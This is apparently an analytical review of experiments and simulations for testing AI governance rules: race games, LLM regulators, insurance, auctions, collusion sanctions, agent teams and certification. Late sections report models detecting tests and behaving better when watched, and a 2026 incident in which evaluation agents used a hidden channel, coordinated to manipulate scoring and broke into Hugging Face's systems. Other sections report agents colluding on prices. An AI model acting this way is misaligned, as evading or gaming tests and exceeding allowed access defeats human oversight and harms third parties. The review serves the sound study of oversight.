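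When the race is short and the prize is large, the other payoffs hardly matter and the main results follow from simple arithmetic. Let the prize be 1, and count earnings over the time a safe developer needs to finish. Two safe developers tie and get 1/2 each. Two unsafe developers also tie, but they finish s times as fast, so each earns s/2 in the same time and keeps it with probability 1 − p. The pair does better by working safely when

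p > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet either kind. Safe work earns 1/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while unsafe work earns (1 − p)s and (1 − p)s/2. Safe work therefore tends to spread only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Risk of disaster from always working unsafely | Better for the developers | What spreads |
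|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

At a risk of 60%, for example, two safe developers earn 0.5 each. If one switches to unsafe work, it earns 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and its rival gets nothing. If both switch, they earn 0.3 each. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is needed only in this middle range, and that at lower risks regulators would do harm by discouraging risk-taking.

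That conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. The model measures welfare by the developers' average earnings, so a 30% chance of disaster is acceptable if the extra speed raises earnings enough to make up for it. Han and colleagues find the same thresholds when the developers share the damage, but the model leaves out harm to people outside the race. A regulator who cared about those people would want to intervene at a much lower risk.

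Detection has little effect in a short race, because an unsafe developer who is caught loses only one round's income and can still win the prize. Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would be similarly small beside a prize worth billions. In a long race, where regular income matters more than the prize, safe development becomes dominant once either detection or disaster is likely enough. A regulator using the model would therefore need to know how close the race is to its end, which AI developers disagree about.

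### Punishing and rewarding rivals

A sequel, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), lets safe developers respond to their rivals' behavior. A punisher slows down a rival that worked unsafely, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. A rewarder speeds up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Both give up some of their own speed to do this.

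Suppose again that unsafe work moves a developer 1.5 steps per round. If a punisher can take 0.75 steps from an unsafe rival by giving up 0.75 of its own, the formula in the paper implies that punishers do at least as well as unsafe developers at risks above about 67%, instead of 78%. If it can take all 1.5 steps, neither developer advances, and the threshold drops to 33%. Punishment can therefore work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target, whereas reward works only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. For example, giving a recipient one step at the loss of half a step also lowers the threshold to 67%.

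Rewarders stay rare in the simulations because safe developers who accept help without giving any do better. Rewarders still help safe work spread, since they replace unsafe developers and are then replaced by safe developers who give no rewards. In the middle range of risk, punishment usually reduces unsafe work at least as much as reward does. At low risk, strong punishment that takes little from the punisher also suppresses unsafe work that the model counts as beneficial, while reward does not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and punishment when the risk is clearly high.

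This advice has the same weakness as the earlier model, because over-regulation at low risk is a loss only if developers' earnings are the right measure. The model also lets only safe developers punish others, and only for unsafe work. Han and colleagues note that real companies may slow down a competitor for worse reasons, and by means such as hacking. Volunteers given the power to punish might use it against whoever is ahead, and an experiment could measure how often they do.

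The copying process is also hard to match to the AI industry. It describes how habits spread among many developers over many races, but the industry has about five leading developers and perhaps only one race that matters.

### The race with volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a version of this race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

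Each participant played a company competing with one other company. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental currency, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe company earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and the two split it if they tied.

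A winner who had always chosen unsafe lost all earnings from the race with a probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. The risk was proportional to the winner's share of unsafe choices, so a winner who chose unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a third of the maximum risk. Participants who lost the race faced no such risk, whatever they had chosen.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe 55.8% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 56.4% at 90%.

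This is a poor result for the race model. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the model predicts that unsafe work will spread at 60% and safe work at 90%. The test is not entirely fair, because the model describes behavior after many rounds of copying and each participant played only one race. But a regulator facing an unprecedented race might also see only one race.

Another possible explanation is that the experiment's rules let participants mix safe and unsafe choices, while the model's thresholds compare developers who are always safe with developers who are always unsafe. The table gives average earnings for a nine-round race, in units of currency, calculated from the rules.

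| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe, each | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe round against an always-safe rival | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always unsafe, each | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A single unsafe round is enough to beat a safe rival, and it carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. The maximum therefore matters a lot to someone who is always unsafe but very little to someone who only wants a narrow lead. If one shortcut could decide a real race, a penalty that grew with the number of violations would have the same weakness.

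The researchers added the 10% treatment later, after seeing that people were not behaving as the original model predicted. Its participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time, significantly more often than those in the other two treatments. However, they took part months later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment and 43% in the 90% treatment. When the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between treatments were no longer significant.

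### What the rival's last move explains

After the null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns and found, most clearly, that participants tended to follow their rival. In one regression, a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round multiplied the odds of choosing unsafe by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. But in the type of regression they had preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect was much smaller and narrowly missed significance. Participants were paired at random, so any resemblance between partners probably comes from playing together, and the pair baselines may absorb some of the effect the regression is supposed to measure. Participants therefore seem likely to respond to their rivals to some extent, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

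The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only after a round in which both participants had chosen safe, and only in a regression that controlled for each participant's first choice. Without that control, the effect was not significant. In a simpler regression, participants who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe.

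Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind, but self-interest would produce it too. A player who is certain to lose the race earns 1.4 units more per round by choosing the unsafe option, whatever the rival does, and faces no risk because only winners can suffer a setback. A player who is well ahead can protect the prize by playing safe. A real developer in second place can still cause a disaster, so the experiment gives trailing players less reason to play safe than they would have in reality.

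The researchers also built a new evolutionary model with a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. The model reproduces the general pattern across the three treatments. But they added the strategy because of what participants had done, and the best fit requires β = 0.01, which makes the copying of strategies close to random. The fit therefore shows that simple rules can describe the data, but it doesn't show that the model could have predicted them.

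Fernández Domingos and Han advise policymakers to reduce competitive pressure instead of focusing only on each developer's own risk. Their experiment did not test this advice. As they acknowledge, every participant had one rival and competed for the same winner-take-all prize, and only the maximum risk varied. The advice may still be right. In other contest experiments they cite, people often took greater risks when more of the prize went to the winner or when they were unlikely to win. But those experiments mostly leave out the repeated trade-off between speed and safety.

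A direct test would vary the prize. Some pairs could compete for 100 units, others could split the units 70–30, and a third group could split them equally regardless of who finished first. Experimenters could measure the response to a rival's last move by replacing the rival with a program that chose at random and telling participants so, or by hiding the rival's moves from some participants. They could also add an oversight institution, such as an inspector who sometimes takes back the half step gained by an unsafe round. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves suggest testing transparency, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns.

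### Language models as regulators, developers and users

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, added a regulator to the game and replaced the human players with language models. One model plays a developer who follows or ignores the safety rules. A second plays a regulator who is strict or lenient, and a third plays a user who decides whether to adopt the product. The three do not communicate. The researchers used GPT-4o for all three roles in some games and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, in others.

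The table gives the payoffs when the user adopts AI, unsafe AI is harmful, and strict regulation is cheap. The bonus is what the government pays a regulator for catching an unsafe developer.

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Strict | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Lenient | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Strict | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 + bonus |
| Unsafe | Lenient | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

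If the user refuses the product, nobody gains anything, and a safe developer or strict regulator still pays its costs. The setup resembles an inspection game. The developer saves 0.5 by ignoring the rules but loses 1.5 if the regulator is strict, so it should comply when it thinks the chance of a strict regulator is above one-third. The regulator has no reason to be strict with a safe developer, and it has reason to be strict with an unsafe one only if the bonus exceeds 1.

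The main policy question is whether the public should be able to see the regulator's record. In some games, users could see it and adopted AI only if the regulator was strict. A lenient regulator then gets nothing, so being strict is always the better choice when its cost is low. The researchers also tried a tenfold increase in the cost of strictness, a milder form of unsafe AI that still gave users a payoff of 0.8, and bonuses of different sizes. The next table compares the usual outcomes of one-round games with those of an earlier evolutionary model with the same payoffs.

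| Condition | Evolutionary model | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's record hidden | Users adopt, developers unsafe, regulators lenient | Users mostly refuse, others mixed | Like GPT-4o if strictness is cheap; adoption, safety and strictness if costly |
| Record public, strictness cheap | Adoption, safety, strictness | Same as evolutionary model | Refusal, unsafe AI, leniency |
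| Record public, strictness costly | Refusal, unsafe AI, leniency | Mostly adoption, safety, strictness | Same as evolutionary model |

Publishing the regulator's record therefore encouraged safe development in GPT-4o's games and eliminated it in Mistral's. If we trust a simulated ranking only when several models agree, we can't use this study to answer its main policy question.

Some choices also made no sense given the payoffs. When the record was hidden and unsafe AI was mild, a user gained at least 0.8 by adopting, whatever the others did, but GPT-4o's users mostly refused if regulation was costly. Mistral's regulators stayed strict with safe developers even when this cost them 5 units and gained them nothing. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models mix the payoffs with opinions about AI and regulators from their training data, which is plausible. If so, the payoffs did not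 induce the intended preferences, and the games partly measured what people write about AI regulation.

When the same three players played ten rounds together, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while its users distrusted AI throughout. Mistral's players became less cooperative at first and then recovered. The researchers also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator, in games where the record was public and being strict reduced the regulator's payoff only slightly. In nearly every case, the most common outcome for both models was then that users refused the AI, developers made it unsafe and regulators were lenient. GPT-4o had done the opposite without a personality, so adding one sentence to a prompt changed the result more than most of the policy variables did.

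Buscemi and colleagues did not run the game with people, and both models are now old. The game is still worth keeping because it has only eight outcomes, so volunteers could learn it in minutes. A laboratory could also use it to compare a public record directly with a hidden one.

### Insuring the companies that use AI

In August, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) released a much more detailed simulation, in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, of companies that buy AI rather than develop it. In the simulation, 300 companies in 11 sectors choose among four AI vendors, four private insurers and an insurer of last resort over 300 days, divided into 100 rounds. Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, decides whether each company adopts AI, renews its contract or buys insurance, and bargains over prices.

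The losses come from a real AI agent doing office tasks, such as cleaning up files and updating records, in an isolated workspace. A program checked 68,058 attempts for errors, and formulas converted the errors into financial losses. Yuan and colleagues ran the simulation three times with insurance and three times without. Each run with insurance used the same companies and the same record of AI errors as its matching run without insurance.

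| Average of three runs | With insurance | Without insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using AI at the end | 84.38% | 74.97% |
| Bankruptcies, of 300 companies | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| Total capital, start = 100 | 103.86 | 101.85 |

Adoption was higher with insurance in all three pairs of runs, by 5.9, 13.4 and 8.9 percentage points. The gap was much larger earlier on, so insurance mainly made companies adopt sooner. The bankruptcy figures are based on 4 failures in the three runs with insurance and 13 in the three without, which is too few to estimate the effect precisely. The researchers also varied 7 features of the simulation, such as the price of insurance and the severity of losses, in 14 further comparisons. Insurance raised adoption in all 14, but they all used the same random seed.

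Companies paid $7.8 million in premiums and received $4.7 million in claims, so they lost money on insurance as a group. Total capital rose anyway because it includes the insurers' capital, so premiums and claims cancel out. The gain came mostly from wider use of AI, which the simulation makes profitable on average.

The simulation leaves out moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care, which is the main objection to insurance. Suppose a company can pay $5,000 for human review that cuts the chance of a $100,000 loss from 20% to 10%. Without insurance, review saves the company $10,000 on average, so it is worth buying. If an insurer covers 80% of losses, review saves the company only $2,000, so the company stops paying for it and the expected loss doubles. Companies in the simulation can't respond this way because the AI agent makes the same errors with or without insurance.

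A related problem is adverse selection, in which the companies most likely to have losses are the most eager to buy insurance, which drives up premiums until careful companies drop out. Yuan and colleagues held both problems constant to isolate the effect of sharing losses, and they say the results do not show that every insurance scheme would be beneficial. But this simplification leaves out the main argument for insurance as a form of oversight, which is that insurers would demand precautions. The simulation can therefore suggest that insurance makes companies more willing to use AI, but it cannot show whether insurance makes AI safer.

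Some of the validation is circular. Two checks found that the simulated companies never considered more than three of the four vendors and reviewed contracts only when they expired. Both behaviors are rules in the program, so these checks confirm that the code works, not that real companies behave this way. Other checks are more informative, such as the finding that the simulated companies strongly preferred cheaper policies, although a formula written by the researchers determines the final choice.

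The benefits of insurance are partly built into the program too. When insurance is available, the program gives more weight to other companies' use of AI and slightly lowers the score a company needs to adopt AI. It also makes uninsured losses cause far more panic than losses the insurer pays for. The finding that insurance calms the market therefore follows largely from the researchers' assumptions.

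The most revealing comparison is with companies that follow hand-written decision rules instead of using a language model. With insurance available, these rule-based companies reached 75.84% adoption and averaged 4.67 bankruptcies, almost the same as the language-model companies without insurance. Only 41% of the rule-based companies were insured, compared with 82% of the language-model companies. Changing how companies made decisions therefore mattered about as much as offering insurance. Yuan and colleagues take the difference as a sign of what language models add, but determining which kind of simulated company is more realistic would require data on real companies.

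Two further assumptions favor insurance. First, simulated insurers pay valid claims at once, before the program checks whether a company has gone bankrupt, whereas real insurers may take months or dispute the claim. Second, no single fault in the simulation hits all of a vendor's customers together. Insurers may have most reason to fear such a fault, because with only a few leading AI models in use, it would produce thousands of claims on the same day.

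A laboratory experiment could add what the simulation leaves out. Participants would play companies that can pay for precautions. One group would have insurance and another would not. In a third group, the insurer could inspect companies and refuse to cover careless ones. The experimenters would count precautions and accidents as well as adoption.

### Auctioning approval

Theorists have proposed other arrangements that would suit a laboratory, but nobody appears to have simulated them with realistic participants. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme to address the problem that developers gain nothing by exceeding a minimum standard. The regulator still rejects any model that falls below a threshold. It then pairs the approved models at random and gives the developer of the safer model in each pair a premium, such as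 a tax credit or faster review. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get back what they spent on safety.

Suppose developers value the premium at anywhere from $0 to $50 million, with every value equally likely, and each knows only its own. In equilibrium, a developer who values it at v million dollars spends v²/100 million dollars more than the threshold requires. One with a value of $40 million spends an extra $16 million and beats 80% of rivals, so its average gain is 0.8 × 40 − 16 = $16 million. If it spent $9 million extra instead, it would beat 60% of rivals and gain an average of 0.6 × 40 − 9 = $15 million.

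Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises compliance by 20% and participation by up to 15% compared with a threshold alone. They calculated these figures from the equilibrium formulas, although they call them empirical. In a separate simulation, a developer did worse by departing from the formula while others followed it. Neither exercise involved people, who might misunderstand the rules, overspend to win or give up after losing. People bid above the equilibrium in first-price auctions, so they might overspend here too.

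The comparison is also uneven, because only the auction includes a premium. A fairer experiment would give both treatments the same budget, and the regulator in the threshold treatment could spend it on inspections or divide it among all approved developers. Participants should also be able to talk to each other, as in a test of audit tournaments, because developers could agree to do little more than the minimum and take turns winning the premium.

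The scheme requires a single score that measures how safe a model is and rises with every dollar spent on safety, and a laboratory test would still take such a score for granted. Real developers could spend the money on raising the score without making the model safer. An experimenter could examine this by letting participants choose between improving a product's hidden quality and improving only its test result.

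### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Bornstein and colleagues also describe a 2025 model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari in which a general-purpose developer builds an AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Laufer and colleagues predict that safety rules can backfire if they apply to only one of the two, but can improve safety if they apply to both.

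An invented example shows how a weak rule could do this. A product earns $20 million, plus $4 million for each unit of safety up to six, and the two companies split the revenue equally. A unit of safety costs the developer $1 million and the specialist $3 million. Without any rule, the developer provides six units, because each unit brings it $2 million in revenue, and the specialist adds none.

Now suppose a law forbids specialists to sell products with fewer than five units of safety. The developer can stop providing any safety, because the specialist has to provide all five units. The specialist spends $15 million on them, receives $20 million in revenue and stays in business. The developer's profit rises from $16 million to $20 million, and the product's safety falls from six units to five.

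A stricter seven-unit rule would raise safety to seven, because the specialist could still barely cover the cost. Applying the five-unit rule to the developer as well would prevent the fall in safety, because the developer would have to provide five units itself and would again find it profitable to provide six. Pretests therefore have to examine the size of the standard and the choice of whom to regulate together.

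This prediction is unusually easy to test in a laboratory, because the experimenter can assign all these costs and revenues to pairs of participants. Four treatments would be enough. The theory predicts average safety of six units with no rule, five with the weak rule for specialists, seven with the strict rule for specialists, and six with the weak rule for both.

People might not behave as predicted. Under the weak rule, the specialist's profit falls from $22 million to $5 million while the developer's rises. Some specialists may be angry enough to refuse to sell, just as cheated cartel members reported their partners at a cost to themselves. A developer who expected this would keep providing some safety, so the weak rule would do less harm. Real specialists may be less willing than volunteers to give up a profit out of anger, so the experiment should also vary how much a refusal costs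 them.

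## Testing rules on the AI agents that will be subject to them

Some oversight rules will govern AI agents directly, such as by limiting what an agent may access or by fining the company that runs it. Researchers can test these rules on the same models that will have to follow them, so the models don't need to behave like people. Memorization also matters less. If an agent follows a rule in a test because its training data explained the rule, it will have the same knowledge in its real work.

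The test is still informative only to the extent that the tested agent matches the deployed one. Changing an agent's model, instructions, tools or permitted decisions can change its behavior. Stakes are also hard to reproduce. A fine in a simulated market only lowers a number in the agent's prompt, so it deters the agent only to the extent that training and instructions make the agent try to keep that number high. The company would pay a real fine, and it might respond by rewriting the instructions or switching models. A test that includes only agents can't show how the company would respond.

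### Simulated governments and their judge

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) put AI agents in charge of simulated governments. Each agent played one institution, such as the treasury or the parliament, under one of three authority structures. The "communist" structure concentrated power in a small executive. The "federal" one separated the executive, legislature and courts and added an audit office. The "socialist" one had an elected parliament, a constitutional court and formal roles for labor organizations and cooperatives. The names are labels for stylized rules and do not describe real countries.

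Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored 28,112 transcript segments for 14 kinds of corruption, such as bribery and falsified records. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment scored above a set threshold. The table gives the share of runs with a governance failure.

| Model | Communist | Federal | Socialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 75% | 30% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40% | 80% | 10% |
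| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure mattered more than the choice of model, except for models that failed almost every time. Changing the structure moved GPT-5-mini's failure rate by up to 58 percentage points and Claude's by up to 70, while swapping one of these models for the other moved the rate by at most 48. But under the socialist structure, failure rates ranged from 10% to 100% across the six models, so a government choosing among all six would still need to be careful.

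S P and Kumaraguru suggest that sufficiently capable models overwhelm any structure. This is hard to accept because the models that always failed are small and far less capable than Claude, which had the lowest rates under two of the three structures. The small models may have failed because they are worse at keeping to their assigned roles.

Each percentage comes from only 8 to 12 runs, so Claude's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 45% under the socialist structure and as low as 44% under the federal one. The structures also differ in many ways, including the number of agents, so the experiment can't show which rule caused the difference. GPT-5-mini's results followed broadly the same pattern without the political labels, which suggests that the labels alone don't explain it.

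The automated judge is a bigger concern. In a check on 200 random segments, people agreed with 82% of the judge's corruption flags, and the judge caught 74% of the segments that people considered corrupt. S P and Kumaraguru infer that their rates are slightly too low. That might be true of segments, but it doesn't follow for runs, because a single false alarm can turn a clean run into a failure. If all the segments came from the 180 runs in the table, each run had about 156 on average. A judge that wrongly flagged one clean segment in 200 would then flag 54% of clean runs. The thresholds for counting a failure are stricter than the flag that people checked, so the problem is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it. Having people read the highest-scoring segment in each of the 147 failed runs would have been less work and more informative than the check on random segments.

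### Telling the truth to a matching system

A program can compute how well some institutions worked, so they don't need a judge. One example is matching rules, which assign doctors to hospitals or students to schools without using prices. A regulator could use a matching rule to assign auditors to AI developers.

Under the rule Boston once used to assign students to schools, a student who lists a popular school first and is rejected may find that her second choice has already filled up with students who listed it first. She may therefore do better by listing her second choice first. Deferred acceptance removes this incentive by making every acceptance provisional. If her second choice gives her priority over a student it has provisionally accepted, she takes that student's place. She loses nothing by trying for her real favorite first, so ranking schools truthfully is always her best strategy.

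In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested five matching rules on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents sought places with five others, and every agent knew everyone's true preferences. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of rule, model, set of preferences and wording. They also ran markets without a matching rule, in which agents negotiated in ordinary language for up to 30 rounds.

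A match is stable if no two parties would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When the program paired agents at random to negotiate, the share never exceeded 60%.

The table compares how often AI agents and people reported their preferences truthfully. Adjusted deferred acceptance gives up some stability so that more applicants get a place they prefer, and applicants can occasionally benefit from lying. Under random order, applicants choose one after another.

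| Rule | Is honesty always best? | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | about 55% | 95% |
| Adjusted deferred acceptance | No | about 70% | 87% |
| Random order | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |

People were more honest under the adjusted rule, while AI agents were more honest under the original one, as theory predicts. A regulator who relied on human experiments to get truthful reports from AI agents would therefore choose the wrong rule. The human figures for random order come from experiments with different instructions, so the comparison with AI agents is rougher there. Under the Boston rule, where lying often helps, the agents lied often, and those that did usually got a place at least as good as honesty would have got them.

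Theory did not fully predict the models' behavior, however. Honesty is also always best under a fifth rule, top trading cycles, in which applicants swap priorities with one another. Gemini was less honest under this rule than under the adjusted rule, while GPT-5.2 was more honest. The share of efficient matches across all the markets also fell from 67% to 60% when the prompt described a job market instead of schools or nurseries, although the problem was mathematically the same.

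The agents sometimes named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, though the prompts had not mentioned them. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers should publish explanations of how their institutions work so that future models can learn from them. This could help with an AI reporting rule under which honesty is the best strategy. A new rule would have no such literature, so agents might at first follow it less well than a famous one.

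### A written ban and published sanctions

Matching takes a single decision, but AI agents in a market can respond to one another for many rounds. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules could stop agents from dividing up a market. Two agents ran competing firms that could make the same two goods. In every round, each agent chose how much of each good to produce. The agents could not communicate but could see past prices and output.

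In the earlier experiment that they set out to replicate, firms have an incentive to divide the market. The price of each good is $100 minus half of the total output of that good, and each firm can make one good for $40 a unit and the other for $50. If the firms compete in both goods, the price is about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only the good it can produce more cheaply, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800.

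In one treatment, the agents had no rules against collusion. In another, the prompt included a written ban. In the third, a public document set out a series of sanctions, and a program monitored the market for signs of collusion and applied the sanctions. The program started with a warning, then imposed fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend the firm. Firms could also regain good standing through their conduct.

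As in the inspection game, sanctions deter collusion if the expected loss from them is at least as large as the gain. In the example, colluding earns each firm about $356 more a round. The lightest fine would take $630 of the $1,800 profit, so it deters collusion if colluding firms receive it at least 56% of the time. The heaviest would take all $1,800, so it deters collusion if they receive it only about 20% of the time.

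The researchers ran each treatment 90 times with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using pairs of the same model and pairs of different models. They scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided the market compared with ordinary competition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Published sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
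| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Compared with no rules, sanctions lowered the average score by 1.28 standard deviations, a large effect. Collusion fell in all six combinations of models. The written ban had little effect overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Sanctions reduced collusion even though agents did not obey from the start; 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one enforcement action, and the program issued 427 fines.

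The main weakness is that the program punished some of the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. Agents may therefore have learned to avoid those patterns without competing more. In the example, the two firms could each make 30 units of both goods. The price would still be $70, and each firm would earn $1,500, which is more than it earns by competing. But the collusion score would be zero because the market would look evenly shared. The program also checked for unusually similar output, which might catch this scheme. Average profits fell by 16% under sanctions, but fines account for part of that. Prices and total output would show more directly whether buyers were better off.

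The agents facing sanctions also got a notice every round about their status and how to recover it, so they received more frequent and specific guidance than the agents with only a ban. A fourth treatment with notices but no fines would show how much the penalties contributed. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a regulator shouldn't rely on written instructions alone when agents profit from ignoring them.

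### Naming an agent responsible for safety

AI agents can also cause harm when they have no reason to break a rule. A company may split a project among several agents that each do their part well, while none checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with five Claude models.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how to trade lives against money. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost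 to at least $1,445.

Teams of one manager and eight programmers caught fewer cases than a single agent using the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for the other two models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how a single agent behaves, or from how a team using the same model behaved on another task.

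It didn't reliably help to give the team a group chat, have agents review one another's work, or tell every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. A safety document written by the manager raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. Only the combination worked reliably across models, though it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task.

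Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves it to someone else to act. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap in the sepsis task, but they explained the gap in the news task less well. Another Claude model identified the behaviors from transcripts after seeing how many cases the program had missed, which may have influenced its judgment. This doesn't affect the main result, because the researchers counted missed cases directly.

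The experiment suggests that a rule for companies using teams of agents should require them to write a safety policy and also to name one agent with the authority to fix safety problems. But a single agent's choice is only a convenient benchmark. Catching more cases meant spending more, and the experiment can't show which balance is right.

### Certifying a model for a stated use

All of these experiments test particular rules. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, propose instead to estimate a model's preferences and use the estimate to predict how it would behave under many rules. The model would play games that economists have long used to study generosity, trust and competition. Researchers would vary the payoffs and fit a formula to the model's choices.

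A simplified version of such a formula is

U = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0).

Here x is what the player gets and y is what the other player gets. The number a measures envy, or dislike of having less than the other player, and b measures guilt about having more. In a 2025 experiment by Chen, Hansen, Lu and others, the estimates of envy and guilt were 0.18 and 0.67 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for people. People also gave a weight of 0.10 to doing what would be best if everyone did the same, while GPT-4o's weight was indistinguishable from zero.

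Suppose a player can either keep $10 and leave the other player with $4, or give both $7. With GPT-4o's guilt parameter of 0.67, the unequal outcome is worth 10 − 0.67 × 6 = $5.98, which is less than $7, so the model shares equally. With the human estimate of 0.24, it is worth $8.56, so a typical person keeps the $10.

GPT-4o's choices barely changed when the payoffs did, which is a problem for the method. If a model shares equally whatever the amounts, a guilt of 0.67 may describe its past choices without predicting new ones. Generosity in one game can also do harm in another. When two GPT-4o agents set prices under instructions not to undermine profits, they gradually raised prices to the monopoly level and sometimes above it, cooperating with each other at their customers' expense.

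Chen and colleagues would therefore certify a model only for a stated use. The certificate would specify the model version, instructions, tools, field of work and decisions the agent may make, and it would expire if any of these changed. Evaluators would also have to test the model in situations they had not used to estimate its preferences. If the model later caused harm, its developer would be presumed not negligent, provided that the model had passed and the developer had disclosed information about training and documented its tests. Insurers could also require certificates.

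Such rewards would give developers a reason to train models to pass. A few hundred artificial examples were enough to change GPT-4o's measured preferences, and the training also made one version resist stable collusion on prices. This shows that developers can shape a model's behavior, but also that training for the test could take little data. Chen and colleagues propose drawing each test from an enormous number of possible payoffs, stories and settings. Testers could then detect a model that had merely learned to be "fair", because its choices would not depend on the payoffs. Chen and colleagues would also treat test-detecting software as the equivalent of the "defeat devices" that some carmakers used to cut emissions only during inspections.

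Varying the test should stop a developer from teaching a model the right answers. It would be less effective against a model that responds sensibly to payoffs but behaves better whenever it detects signs of a test. A ban on defeat devices could deter a developer from building one deliberately. But a model could learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, and inspectors would then have no separate software to find.

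### Agents that recognize a test

An AI agent that recognizes a test may realize that its actions have no real consequences, whereas human participants know they are in an experiment but still play for real money. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models could adjust their behavior when they inferred that they were being tested. They also cite research showing that a model can pass an evaluation while keeping goals that its developers don't want.

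Agents have since gone further and interfered with the tests themselves. The agents that used a hidden channel and broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were taking part in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. According to Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They organized efforts to manipulate their evaluations, and about 700 joined the break-in to get information about the evaluation system. Researchers running a pretest should therefore keep the scoring system and its records out of the agents' reach.

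Test recognition can also change which rule looks better. Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability v when it thinks the situation is real, never breaks it when it recognizes a test, and recognizes a share r of tests. The observed rate of violations is then

(1 − r)v.

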